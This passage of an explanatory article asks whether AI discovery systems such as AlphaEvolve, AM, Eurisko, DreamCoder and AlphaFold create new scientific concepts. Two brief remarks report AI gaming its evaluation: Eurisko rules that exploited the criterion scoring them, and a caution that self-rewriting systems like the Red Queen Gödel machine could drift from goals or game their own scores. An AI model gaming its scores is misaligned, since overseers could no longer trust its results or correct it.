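# Do current AI discovery systems create new scientific concepts or search spaces defined by humans?

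## What would count as a new concept, and what does it mean to search a human-defined space?

Scientists now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to predict the shapes of proteins, propose crystals that might be stable, improve algorithms, write research papers and prove theorems. Many of the results are new, but people who study these systems disagree about whether any system has produced a new scientific concept or whether each has found better answers to questions that people had already framed. A new concept, like "gene" or "entropy" in the past, lets people describe and explain a range of things differently. Two discoveries, one from 2026 and one from 1865, show the difference.

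The 2026 discovery is a packing of spheres: an arrangement of equal balls that fills as much of a space as possible. Mathematicians study the problem in any number of dimensions, and it has a practical side. Sending digital information over a noisy channel in the best possible way is mathematically equivalent to finding the densest packing in a high enough dimension, as *Analysis of Conjectural Improvements to Minkowski's Lower Bound on the Sphere Packing Density* (2026) explains. In 43 dimensions the record dated from 1982. Dorofeev, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Extensions of Cross-Sections*, broke it with a computer search. They started from known 48-dimensional lattices (grids of points that repeat regularly) and looked for a good five-dimensional slice, because the 43 dimensions at right angles to the slice then hold the packing. The density follows from a formula that the mathematicians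 John Conway and Neil Sloane had worked out decades earlier:

$$\delta = \frac{s}{2^{43}}\cdot\frac{(6-\beta)^{43/2}}{\sqrt{\det K}}$$

Here δ is the centre density (the share of space the balls fill, divided by the volume of a ball of radius 1), and s is the number of shifted copies of a 43-dimensional grid that the packing combines. The number 6 is the smallest squared distance between points of the original lattice, β measures how far the balls must shrink to make room for the extra copies, and √det K is the volume of the slice's repeating cell. The 1982 packing used a single copy, with β = 0 and det K = 972, and had a density of 195.94. The program changed one vector of the slice at a time using simulated annealing, a method that accepts some bad moves to avoid getting stuck. It found a slice with room for six copies. The cell was larger (det K = 3,072) and the balls smaller (β = 7/24),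 but the six copies more than compensated, raising the density to 226.51. A separate program then checked the result in exact arithmetic.

Rudolf Clausius, a German physicist, had no formula to maximise when he made the 1865 discovery. He had stated in 1850 that heat never passes by itself from a colder body to a warmer one, and according to Orphal (2022), in *Rudolph Clausius (1822–1888) and His Concept of Mathematical Physics*, he needed nearly 15 more years to find the correct mathematical form of that statement. The form uses a new quantity. When a body takes in heat, the quantity rises by the amount of heat divided by the body's absolute temperature. If 1,200 joules flow from one large body at 400 kelvin to another at 300 kelvin, the hot body loses 3 units of the quantity, the cold one gains 4, and the total rises by 1. The reverse flow would also conserve energy, but it would lower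 the total, and it never happens by itself. In *Ueber verschiedene für die Anwendung bequeme Formen der Hauptgleichungen der mechanischen Wärmetheorie*, Clausius named the quantity entropy, after the Greek for transformation, and deliberately made the word resemble "energy" because he thought the two were so closely related. Physicists later used the idea in the statistics of molecules, and engineers used it in the theory of communication.

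Views differ on whether any AI system has done something like what Clausius did. One view is that current systems only search. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) argues that people typically supply the vocabulary, the range of admissible solutions and the standard of success, and that the systems then look for good solutions within those limits. Another view is that searching a space and creating a new one differ in degree, because even a trivial change of rules makes something possible that was impossible before. A third is that trained networks already contain new concepts that people have not yet extracted.

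Whether AI systems create new concepts matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because people have recorded their values in human concepts such as harm and consent. If a system reasoned in concepts that nobody else had, people would find it harder to tell it what they want and to check that it complied.

### The terms, with a bridge as the example

Suppose an engineer asks a program to design a footbridge using only straight steel beams in four lengths, flat plates, and bolts.

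The **representation** is the form in which the program must write each candidate, here a list of parts with the position of every bolt. A beam is a *primitive* of this representation, one of the basic parts from which the program builds everything else. The **search space** is the set of all candidates that the representation can express, including structures that would collapse. A bridge of 50 beams allows 4<sup>50</sup> choices of length, about 10<sup>30</sup>, even without counting the possible positions of the beams. Yet none of those candidates is a suspension bridge, because the parts list has no cable. A space can therefore be too large for anyone to survey and still have limits set by a person.

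The **objective** is the quantity the program has to improve, such as the weight of steel, which should be low. The **verifier** is the procedure that decides whether a candidate is good, in this case a simulation that tests whether the bridge holds under a crowd. One calculation sometimes serves as both, but some problems need a separate check. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a search on the kissing-number problem, which asks how many equal balls can touch a central ball of the same size. The search used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs. The objective was to lower a "loss", a number that measures how badly an arrangement breaks the rules. In theory, a loss of zero means the arrangement is correct. A computer working with rounded decimals can reach zero if the balls have some slack, but if they fit tightly it may only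 reach a very small loss, and someone still has to verify the arrangement exactly.

A **concept** here is a reusable idea that groups cases and lets people explain or predict things they could not before. The triangulated frame is an example. Three beams bolted into a triangle keep their shape, while four bolted into a square fold sideways. An engineer who understands this can predict which roofs, cranes and pylons will be stiff without simulating each one. Suppose the program, which has only ever minimised steel, produces many bridges full of triangles. The designs share a regularity, which becomes a concept when someone, or something, identifies it and applies it to a crane.

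How people arrive at concepts is less settled. In *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?*, Aguilar and Aguirre (2025) draw on the nineteenth-century philosopher C. S. Peirce, who used the term abduction for constraining the hypotheses one will admit in order to generate explanations that are plausible but may be wrong. In their example, a physicist looking for a measure of complexity asks what a quantity like entropy would look like if it rose to a peak and then fell, instead of always rising. The physicist starts with this constraint and looks for a concept that satisfies it. Aguilar and Aguirre think AI methods have mostly left this step out, because those methods optimise answers to well-defined questions and do not generate new questions. But their own account makes concept formation look much like a search under constraints, and they go on to program one of Einstein's steps that way.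 The fact that a system searches therefore does not by itself show that it cannot create new concepts.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Much of this debate uses vocabulary from the philosopher Margaret Boden. *Creativity in a Nutshell* (Boden, 2004) defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable, and distinguishes ideas new to the person who has them from ideas new in history. A student who works out entropy unaided is creative in the first sense, but AI adds a concept to science only if the idea is new in history.

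Boden's **combinational** creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump is a scientific example, because physicians already knew about both hearts and pumps.

**Exploratory** creativity works inside what Boden calls a conceptual space, a style of thinking with its own rules, such as a theory of chemical molecules. A chemist who finds a compound that the theory allows, but that nobody had thought of, is exploring. In a later article, *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), Boden classes the vast majority of original scientific work as exploratory, including most of what Francis Crick and James Watson did.

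In **transformational** creativity, someone changes the rules of the space, and ideas that the old rules excluded become thinkable. Boden's example is benzene. While chemists assumed organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, they could not conceive of benzene as a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped the requirement that the string have open ends, and aromatic chemistry followed.

The scheme is harder to apply to the footbridge. Adding cables to the parts list looks like a transformation, but adding a fifth length of beam also permits bridges that the old list excluded, and nobody would compare that to Kekulé. Boden concedes that there is no clear line between exploring and transforming, that small tweaks are best counted as exploration, and that someone has to judge in each case whether a change is superficial or fundamental. The taxonomy therefore sorts easy cases well but provides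 no measurement for deciding hard ones.

Boden accepted that machines could change rules. By 2004 she could already point to "evolutionary" programs that made random changes to their own rules and bred from the best results. Selecting the best results was harder than making the changes. For images, people still had to do the selecting, because nobody could state what makes a picture good clearly enough for a program to apply it. This is a problem with the verifier, and Cao and Yang see the same problem in science today.

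In *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) have since applied the taxonomy to systems that propose research ideas. They judge that current methods tend to stay at the combinational or exploratory level, with transformational creativity "still elusive". They base these assignments, which describe tendencies, on how each method works and did not test a large sample of ideas for transformations. The survey is therefore a fair report of what specialists expect, but weaker evidence of what the systems have produced.

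### What kind of novelty a result has

The word "discovery" covers several achievements that need different evidence. A *new object* is anything that nobody had made or written down before, including a random arrangement of bolted beams. A *new member of a known category* is a new object that people can already classify. For example, the 43-dimensional packing was new, but it is an "antipode packing", a type Conway and Sloane had already defined. A *new category* is a class that people previously had no way to identify, like Kekulé's ring compounds. A *new explanation* is a new account of why something happens, and it may not need a new category. Harvey explained the movement of the blood with a pump, which was already a familiar device. Entropy was both a new category and a new explanation, a standard most human scientists never meet.

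A new concept can be narrow. The paper that reports the 43-dimensional packing also introduces the "glue radius", a quantity that limits how good the next slice in a series can be. It refines an older quantity of Conway and Sloane's, and few people outside lattice theory will need it. But it does what a concept should, because it settled a question the older bound left open, by showing that the slice behind the new 39-dimensional packing was the best extension of the one before it. Dorofeev and colleagues developed the glue radius without the annealing program, but they disclose that they used Claude and ChatGPT to explore ideas, write code and check derivations, so even here the credit does not divide cleanly between people and machines.

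### Four checks to put to every system

These distinctions turn into four questions that one can ask of any AI system said to have made a discovery:

- Who chose the representation?
- Who chose the objective and the verifier?
- Does the output contain a new category that people can reuse on other cases?
- Who recognised that category and named it?

It may take decades to find out whether a concept is reused. Cao and Yang point out that entropy proved its value through the theories and technologies that followed it, not by improving an existing score. If a concept from a 2026 system has not been reused, it is therefore often too early to tell whether it will be.

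PackingStar, a system for the kissing-number problem, is a fairly clear case of search in a human-defined space, and its results also led to a plausible new concept. In *Finding Kissing Numbers with Game-theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Tao and colleagues (2025) represented the balls by a table of the cosines of the angles between every pair, rather than by their coordinates. Two software players worked on the table, one adding rows and columns and the other deleting weak ones, and both were rewarded for the size of the final table. People therefore chose both the representation and the objective. The system found an arrangement of 1,146 balls in 13 dimensions, where the best of its type since 1971 had 1,130, and more than 6,000 distinct arrangements of equal size in 14 dimensions. The plausible new concept is the "genealogy" of a spherical code, meaning a family of arrangements that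 descend from one exceptional parent. People noticed this category in the output and named it, and Ma and colleagues credit "human abstraction" with turning the patterns into concepts. Mathematicians have already used building blocks that PackingStar uncovered to construct a better arrangement in 18 dimensions.

Qiushi Engine, a team of AI agents from Zhejiang University, is harder to classify. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system improved the known kissing numbers in nineteen different dimensions, largely by changing how it described the problem. In 38 dimensions, for instance, the starting arrangement drew on the shortest vectors of a famous 24-dimensional lattice. The system turned to a second layer of longer vectors and gained 288 balls, for a total of 591,900. In 45 dimensions, it replaced a count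 over millions of vectors with a short list of possible projections and added 252 balls to a record that Dorofeev and colleagues had set that summer.

People supplied Qiushi Engine's objective, which goes back to Isaac Newton's day, and its standard of proof, but the system chose some of its representations as it worked. The representations it chose draw on lattices, codes and other established mathematics. Whether moving from one established description to another changes the search space, or is only a search through a larger space of descriptions, depends on what counts as a change of space.

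## Is changing a space really different from searching one?

Qiushi Engine changed the space it was searching when it switched between descriptions of its sphere arrangements. If every such change is also a search through some larger space, then "AI systems only search" is true but trivial, because it is equally true of human scientists such as Clausius and Kekulé.

### Discovery as problem solving

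In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon accepted that consequence. Someone solving a puzzle starts from a position, makes allowed moves, and uses rules of thumb to choose moves towards the goal. Simon thought that scientists do the same with hypotheses, and that discovery therefore needs no separate theory.

Simon and his colleagues Pat Langley and Gary Bradshaw built a series of programs called BACON to show how this could work. BACON looks for laws in tables of numbers. Take Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to the time P it needs for one orbit. D and P rise together, so the program tries the ratio D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as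 Earth is, and its year is 11.86 times as long. Dividing 5.2³ by 11.86² gives 1.00, the same value as for Earth.

Kepler's law needs only the two quantities already in the table. Black's law, which gives the final temperature when two substances mix, is harder to find. Bradshaw, Langley and Simon, in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, describe a way to reach it by postulating a hidden property of each substance and expecting the law to have a symmetrical form. Suppose a kilogram of water at 20 °C and a kilogram of oil at 80 °C settle at 40 °C. If only mass and temperature mattered, the mixture would settle at 50 °C. Giving each liquid a number, which physicists call its specific heat, explains the difference. With 1 for water and 0.5 for oil, the law gives 40 °C and predicts that two kilograms of the same oil, mixed with the same kilogram of water, would settle at 50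 °C.

Specific heat does not appear in the table, and it works for new mixtures, so BACON did add a concept to its vocabulary. But the concept was new only to the program, since Joseph Black had reached it in the eighteenth century. The researchers had also chosen the columns of the table and written the rule for when the program postulates a property.

### Searching for rules

Simon's programs search for laws. In *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (2006), the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins argued that one can search for the rules of a conceptual space in much the same way. To show this, he put Boden's scheme into mathematical form.

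The framework starts with a universe U that contains every possible concept. A set of rules, R, defines which part of U counts as the conceptual space, such as the molecules that chemists of a given period consider possible. A second set, T, describes how a particular creator moves through U, and a third, E, determines which of the concepts found are valuable. An expert organist and a beginner who both harmonise a tune in the style of Bach work under the same R, but the expert has a far better T.

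R consists of statements in some language, so one can treat every possible set of rules as a point in a larger space and search that space with its own moves and its own test of quality. Kekulé's step from open strings of carbon to rings is a move from one point to another. Wiggins calls transformational creativity exploratory creativity at the meta-level, meaning one level up. A new set of rules passes the minimal test if it admits at least one new idea that counts as valuable under the existing E. Kekulé's rings passed because they explained the chemical data better, and explaining the data was already the standard before anyone thought of a ring.

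The framework also casts doubt on Boden's view that transformation is the greater achievement. Changing the rules might allow only one new idea, and a dull one, while searching under the old rules might find something everyone else had missed. Boden's scheme also leaves out the case where the rules may permit an idea that a given creator can't reach with their current technique. A better technique is then enough.

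Wiggins keeps the distinction. A field shares R, the rules that define the space, so changing R changes the space for everyone in the field, whereas T, the strategy for searching it, belongs to one creator. He adds that a creator must in some sense be aware of its own rules to search among sets of rules, a condition that matters for machines. If a program breaks a rule by accident and produces something good, Wiggins calls that serendipity.

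Even if two activities have the same mathematical form, engineers may be able to do only one of them. Luke and Cronin observe in *Transformation Is All You Need* that exploratory creativity maps mostly onto well-understood search and optimisation algorithms, and that computer scientists have studied transformational creativity less.

### What a search can reach

Systems that search over computer programs, as AlphaEvolve does, seem to weaken the contrast further. A general-purpose language such as Python is Turing-complete, which means that a Python program can carry out any computation that a computer can, given enough time and memory. The footbridge program had no cable in its parts list, but a Python program can define a cable and simulate how it hangs. If the engineer had asked for Python programs instead of parts lists, the suspension bridge would have been in the search space from the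 start. On this view, defining a new function never enlarges the space, because one can always replace the function's name with its full text.

This is correct as a claim about what a language can express. But it would also mean that Clausius added nothing to physics by defining entropy, since German could already express the definition. A new term changes how much searching is needed to find an idea.

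Suppose a language has 10 primitives, and the shortest program that solves some task is 12 primitives long. There are 10<sup>12</sup> programs of that length, so a system that can test only a million of them will almost certainly miss the solution. Now suppose the solution contains the same run of five primitives twice. If the system gives that run a name, the name becomes an eleventh primitive and the solution shrinks to a length of 4. There are 11<sup>4</sup> = 14,641 programs of that length, so the system can test them all with less than 2% of its million tests. Naming the run doesn't change which computations the language can express, but it makes this solution feasible to find.

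A weakness of this reply is that the system also has to find the right run of five. It could list all 10<sup>5</sup> = 100,000 candidates within its budget, but the difficult part is knowing which one to name. Trying each as the eleventh primitive and searching the resulting programs of length 4 would take about 1.5 billion tests.

### Two conditions for a useful primitive

Cao and Yang treat inventing primitives and choosing which ones to keep as separate obstacles. The first, which they call the *vocabulary gap*, is that current systems inherit their concepts from the data people give them and rarely determine on their own that they need another. The second, the *verifier gap*, is that a system may be unable to assess a new primitive's value.

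They define a useful primitive relative to a family of tasks F and a search budget B. Let L(π) be the length of the primitive's definition, and let L<sup>B</sup>(f) be the length of the shortest solution to task f that the system can find within the budget. If it finds none, the length counts as infinite. The first condition is *amortised compression*, which requires the primitive to repay the cost of its own definition over the whole family:

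$$L(\pi)+\sum_{f\in F}L^{B}_{\text{with }\pi}(f)\;<\;\sum_{f\in F}L^{B}_{\text{without }\pi}(f)$$

Suppose ten tasks have solutions of 40 symbols each, 400 in total, and every solution contains the same 15-symbol passage twice. Defining that passage as a primitive takes 15 symbols and shortens each solution to 12, so the new total is 15 + 120 = 135. A primitive that names the full solution of one task takes 40 symbols and shortens that solution to 1, but the other nine still need 360. The total rises to 401, so this primitive fails the condition because it memorises one answer instead of capturing an idea that other tasks can reuse.

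The second condition, *feasibility extension*, requires that the system become able to solve some tasks it could not previously solve within its budget. The eleventh primitive above meets this condition because it lets the system find a 12-step program within a million tests.

Read literally, the two conditions interfere with each other. If even one task has no solution within the budget before the primitive is added, the total on the right is infinite, so any finite total on the left is smaller even if the primitive compresses nothing. If a task remains unsolvable afterwards, both totals are infinite and no primitive can pass. A simple fix is to measure compression only on tasks the system can solve both with and without the primitive, and to count newly solvable tasks separately.

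The definition also makes the boundary depend on computing power. A system that could run 10<sup>12</sup> tests would not need the eleventh primitive to find the 12-step program. Simon and Wiggins are therefore right that there is no absolute line between searching a space and changing it. For a system with a fixed amount of computing power, though, changing the space can still determine whether it solves a problem.

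In the milder form of the verifier gap, people know what success would look like but have to wait for it, as with a drug that needs years of clinical trials. In the more severe form, the tasks that would show the primitive's value do not exist yet, because nobody can state them without the primitive. Cao and Yang disagree here with Wiggins, whose minimal test relies on the old standard of value. Kekulé's benzene fits Wiggins's account well, but entropy, whose value became clear mainly through later theories, fits it only partly.

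### The ladder of autonomy

Cao and Yang use the two gaps to sort existing systems into four levels, from L0 to L3.

| Level | What the system can change | Who supplies the verifier | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; it answers a request without an improvement loop | People judge the answer | Standard chat assistants, basic tool-using agents |
| L1 | Its candidate solutions, which it improves round after round | People supply a fixed one | FunSearch, AlphaEvolve, coding agents with unit tests, theorem provers with proof checkers |
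| L2 | Some of its abstractions, or its hypotheses and experimental plans | People still supply it, as a benchmark, simulation or goal | DreamCoder, Stitch, The AI Scientist, AI co-scientist, autonomous laboratories |
| L3 | Its primitives, in any domain, which it invents, stores and reuses | The system builds and revises its own | None |

FunSearch, like AlphaEvolve, evolves computer programs. Stitch extracts reusable functions from large collections of code, The AI Scientist writes machine-learning papers, and AI co-scientist proposes research hypotheses.

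The ladder is useful, but L2 combines two different abilities. DreamCoder adds named functions to the language in which it writes later programs. The AI Scientist chooses among research ideas written in English and may never need a new term. Qiushi Engine presumably belongs at this level too, since it changed representations under an objective that people had set. Cao and Yang assign the levels by looking at how each system works. They do not measure whether anything a system added meets their two conditions, and they describe the framework as mainly conceptual. Their decision to leave the top level empty therefore rests on expert judgement rather than an experiment.

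L3 is also a very high bar, and it is a little unfair to hold a single AI system to it, because among humans meeting it takes a whole profession. According to Cao and Yang, the scientific community copes with the verifier gap partly by letting many researchers follow their curiosity and finding out later which concepts were fruitful. An individual scientist who invents a concept usually cannot tell how fruitful it will be in fifty years.

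The Red Queen Gödel machine, a 2026 system that rewrites its own code, is a partial exception on the verifier side because its evaluator evolves along with it. Cao and Yang caution that such systems could drift from their original goals or learn to game their own scores, so the ability that makes them open-ended would also make them hard to control.

### AM and the invention of numbers

As a thought experiment, Cao and Yang propose showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model that has never been exposed to mathematics, to see whether it comes up with the concept of number. They say no current system does this. A program from 1976 came surprisingly close to doing so.

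The program, Douglas Lenat's AM (Automated Mathematician), started from elementary concepts about sets and lists, which it stored as short LISP programs. It modified and combined these programs, using a large set of rules of thumb to choose what to try next and which results to treat as interesting.

*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) reconstructs how AM got to numbers. Lenat had supplied a test for whether two lists are equal, and AM loosened it into a test for whether two lists have the same size. One of AM's rules, CANONIZE, then searched for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same size became identical. The method it found was to replace every element with the symbol T, so the lists (cat, dog, sun) and (red, blue, green) both became (T, T, T). AM now had a class of lists that differed only in length. It treated this class as a concept worth exploring, and Lenat named it "Numbers".

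Much of AM's later progress built on this class. The program found that some factorisations of numbers, though not most, consist of a pair, and it made the numbers with such factorisations, the primes, a separate concept. When it restricted addition to primes, it arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, known since the eighteenth century, that every even number is the sum of two primes.

In *Discovery Systems*, an earlier paper with the same main title, Haase (1986) calculated that multiplication was only one modification away from AM's starting concepts, and the operation that lists a number's divisors only five. An exhaustive search would have reached both eventually, but Haase thought that the concepts AM formed along the way focused the search and showed which results deserved attention. He described such programs as searches that reconfigure their own search space, which is close to the distinction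 Cao and Yang drew forty years later.

### What Lenat later admitted

In the abstract of *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat conceded that AM's changes to pieces of code produced so many good mathematical concepts only because LISP and mathematics are deeply related. For example, a program that adds a number repeatedly performs multiplication, and replacing the addition with multiplication makes it compute powers. A small edit to the code leads from one good mathematical concept to another, and the credit for that belongs largely to the people who designed the language.

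Lenat learned this when he tried to make a program improve its own rules of thumb. AM had stopped making progress because its original rules did not suit the new fields it had opened up. Its successor, Eurisko, was supposed to discover better ones. But when Lenat applied the same kinds of edit to rules of thumb, the resulting rules were almost always useless and sometimes harmful. He got further after building a new language that split each rule into dozens of separate parts, so that small edits usually made sense again. A person had changed the representation after the search stalled, although Lenat says the new language took shape partly through evolution as well as design.

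Eurisko then had some successes, such as designing fleets for the war game Traveller. The journalist George Johnson reports that most of its human opponents surrendered within the first few minutes of battle. In his account, a programmer supplied the elementary concepts, and standards encoded in the program determined which of the concepts derived from them survived. Eurisko could also revise the rules that judged what was worth pursuing, and this exposed it to the verifier gap. Cao and Yang recount that some rules became parasitic and exploited the criterion that scored them. Lenat reports that the program's attempts to rewrite its own control code always produced bugs.

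In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown then asked where the meaning of a machine-made concept resides. A list of Ts is a number only to someone who knows how to use it as one, and for AM much of that knowledge was in LISP and in Lenat's head. Haase accepted their explanation but found it incomplete, because a convenient language does not explain how AM kept extending its vocabulary.

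Haase also found a more specific reason why AM stopped. CANONIZE recognised only a few simple ways of altering lists, such as reordering or deleting elements. Its output, a row of identical symbols, had no structure it could recognise, so the rule that had produced numbers never worked a second time. Haase concluded that a discovery program's vocabulary will stop growing unless the program can use the concepts it produces as input.

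Cao and Yang sensibly conclude from AM that a supposed concept should be tested by removing it and checking whether the system gets worse. Lenat's "Numbers" would probably pass this test. By Haase's account, all of AM's more significant discoveries were in number theory, which AM could not have begun without that class. AM used the class as a primitive, even though a person recognised what it was and other people had invented the concept long before.

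### DreamCoder's growing library

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, has a more systematic way to decide which pieces to name. As Cao and Yang describe it, the system alternates between "wake" and "sleep" phases. It first writes programs that solve a set of tasks, then turns fragments that recur in those programs into library functions and repeats the process with the larger library.

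This avoids much of the difficulty with the 100,000 candidate fragments. The system does not have to try them all, because a fragment that has already helped to solve several easier tasks is much more likely to be useful than one chosen at random. The method needs some tasks that are solvable in the original language, since it takes its fragments from their solutions. It also favours fragments that have been useful so far, so it does not help with a concept that would be useful only in tasks nobody has posed.

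Cao and Yang accept that DreamCoder does a limited version of what they ask for. It invents reusable primitives that lead to further solutions, so machines can do more than combine the primitives people give them. DreamCoder is limited because it works with formal languages and people supply both the tasks and the standard of success.

### Easy and hard problems

For Ruairidh Battleday and Samuel Gershman, two cognitive scientists at Harvard, the central issue is who supplies the tasks. *Artificial intelligence for science* (Battleday and Gershman, 2024) calls finding a good solution the "easy problem" of science once somebody has specified the inputs, the outputs and a measure of error, though the work can still be enormously demanding. The "hard problem" is coming up with the specification. In their view, great scientists are no better than others at optimising, but they find exceptional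 problems to optimise.

Part of their argument concerns programs in Simon's tradition, such as STAHLp (1986), which rediscovered the role of oxygen from two eighteenth-century beliefs. One was that mercury consists of calx of mercury (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston, a substance that chemists thought escaped from burning things. The other was that calx of mercury consists of mercury and a colourless gas. Together, they imply that calx consists of itself plus phlogiston plus the gas. Cancelling the calx on both sides leaves phlogiston plus the gas equal to nothing. STAHLp detects this contradiction, lists possible repairs and picks the one that disturbs the fewest other beliefs, which brings oxygen into the first reaction.

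The reasoning is sound, but Battleday and Gershman point out how much the programmers had settled beforehand. STAHLp began with a problem that had taken Antoine Lavoisier years to formulate. Chemists in continental Europe did not think that air could enter into chemical combinations, so they did not consider a gas a possible ingredient. They also had many other observations, some of which conflicted. And the contradiction "something equals nothing" matters only to someone who insists that the two sides of a reaction must balance. Lavoisier had to turn the conservation of mass into a practical tool before he could use it that way.

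The point also applies outside revolutions. Every doctoral student has to find a question worth working on, and scientists often revise the question while they are answering it. James Clerk Maxwell modelled magnetism as spinning vortices in a medium. Neighbouring vortices would have rubbed against each other, so he put small wheels between them, like the idle wheels in a machine. The wheels then turned out to represent electric current well, and Maxwell widened the problem to include it.

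In 2024, Battleday and Gershman concluded that the algorithms of the time could not solve the hard problem, or even make the modest conceptual advances that graduate students make.

Their strongest statement was that systems of this kind would never generate new scientific problems, because the knowledge for doing so lay with the team that had set them up. This was too sweeping even when they wrote it, since programs that set themselves problems already existed. PowerPlay, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2013, keeps searching for the simplest task it cannot yet solve, together with a change to itself that solves it. As Cao and Yang note, the designer still fixes what makes a task worth adding. A machine can therefore generate problems, but it is difficult for it to generate one that matters to science.

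The argument about where the knowledge lies is also weaker for language models than for STAHLp. STAHLp contained a handful of rules about reactions, whereas a language model is trained on many papers in which scientists explain why they chose a question and why they gave up on an earlier one. Battleday and Gershman acknowledge that natural language can capture some of the structure of scientific knowledge, and they leave open whether The AI Scientist and its successors will make radical discoveries. The AI Scientist already proposed its own research ideas in 2024, within a code template and an objective that people provided.

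Battleday and Gershman list the choice of representation among the things the human team settles in advance, but Qiushi Engine has since chosen some of its own representations. That is a counterexample to the broad form of the claim, though it covers only part of the hard problem, because people still supplied the objective.

A narrower version of the claim still stands. As of July 2026, Cao and Yang knew of no general system that detects a persistent failure in its own concepts, invents new ones to replace them and revises its standards to match. They also cite Tom Zahavy's argument that language models struggle to make the abductive jumps behind major theories. To refute the narrower claim, a system would need to start from a broad aim such as explaining more of the data, find that the accepted terms of a problem are wrong, and propose a different problem that working scientists choose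 to take up.

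## Did AlphaFold add any new category to biology?

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, was built to solve a problem that biologists had posed half a century earlier. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 main kinds. The chain folds into a shape that strongly influences what the protein does in the cell. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding one shape by experiment can take months or years, so they wanted to compute the shape from the order. AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, can usually do this, and two of its creators shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

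### From a sequence to a structure

AlphaFold 2 takes in a protein's sequence and those of its evolutionary relatives, as Jumper, Evans and colleagues explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). Standard search tools line up the relatives so that matching positions share a column, and this alignment contains clues about shape. Suppose position 12 usually has a positive charge and position 80 a negative one, but in species where 12 has become negative, 80 has become positive. The two positions probably attract each other, so they are probably close together in the folded protein even though they are far apart along the chain. The system can also use the structures of a few relatives if experimenters have already solved them.

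The Evoformer, a stack of 48 network blocks, then updates the alignment and a second table with an entry for every pair of positions. The designers built some geometry into how this table is updated. If A is near B and B is near C, then A cannot be far from C, so the network updates each pair's entry using the entries that link both positions to a third. A final module treats every amino acid as a free-floating rigid piece and moves the pieces into place. The output is the coordinates of every atom heavier than hydrogen, about 7,000 numbers for a protein of 300 amino acids, plus a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid, called pLDDT.

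Jumper and colleagues trained the network on structures that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results, had released by April 2018. They then had an early version predict structures for about 356,000 other sequences and trained the final version partly on those predictions. During training, the main part of the loss compares a predicted structure with the true one from many points of view:

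$$\text{loss}=\frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\left(d_{\max},\ \left\|T_k^{-1}(x_i)-\hat T_k^{-1}(\hat x_i)\right\|\right)$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the predicted position of atom i, and T<sub>k</sub> is the predicted position and orientation of amino acid k, so T<sub>k</sub><sup>−1</sup>(x<sub>i</sub>) is the atom's position in that amino acid's own coordinates. The hats mark the true values, and d<sub>max</sub> caps the penalty for any one atom. Suppose a protein's two equal halves are both correct but meet at the wrong angle, so that every atom in one half is more than d<sub>max</sub> out of place relative to every amino acid in the other. Half of the comparisons then add no penalty and half add the maximum, so the loss is d<sub>max</sub>/2. Further terms train the network on tasks such as filling in hidden letters of the alignment.

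Jumper and colleagues describe AlphaFold's network as trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. The loss does not reward explaining why a chain folds as it does. In the 2020 round of CASP, a blind test on structures that experimenters had solved but not yet released, the network's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

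### AlphaFold 3 and the project in 2026

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, extended the method from proteins to the molecules they interact with, including DNA, RNA and possible drugs. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) reports that the new version relies less on evolutionary relatives, works more directly with atoms, and produces structures by diffusion, which starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step. The paper also says that dropping the parts specific to amino acids let DeepMind train it on nearly all the structural data available. On a standard test of placing small molecules on proteins, AlphaFold 3 got 80.5% right, or 93.2% when given the location of the binding pocket, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (August 2026). Masters and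 colleagues report that the best earlier method got 38% right without the pocket location.

In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, announced a successor to AlphaFold 3 that was more than twice as accurate on a hard test of unfamiliar proteins and molecules. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* had grown to over 260 million predictions by September 2026. Its newest additions include thousands of pairs of viral proteins, which researchers still predicted with AlphaFold 2 and a variant of it. The database has filled many gaps in structural information. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a 2026 review, reports that the number of human proteins with no such information fell from 5,027 to 29.

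DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, told Randolph (*Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, 2026) that this was not surprising, because the company had picked a problem where it could show clearly whether it had succeeded. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* (2026) quotes DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli describing the strategy similarly, as grand challenges with "a concrete goal every project is focused on".

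Most of the four checks are easy to answer for AlphaFold. People chose the objective and the representation, atomic coordinates, which structural biologists had used to record proteins for decades. The verifier is an experiment or an archive of experiments. A single run outputs a list of positions, without grouping the protein with others or naming anything. Any new category AlphaFold has led to must therefore come from comparing many of its outputs.

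### New folds among the predictions

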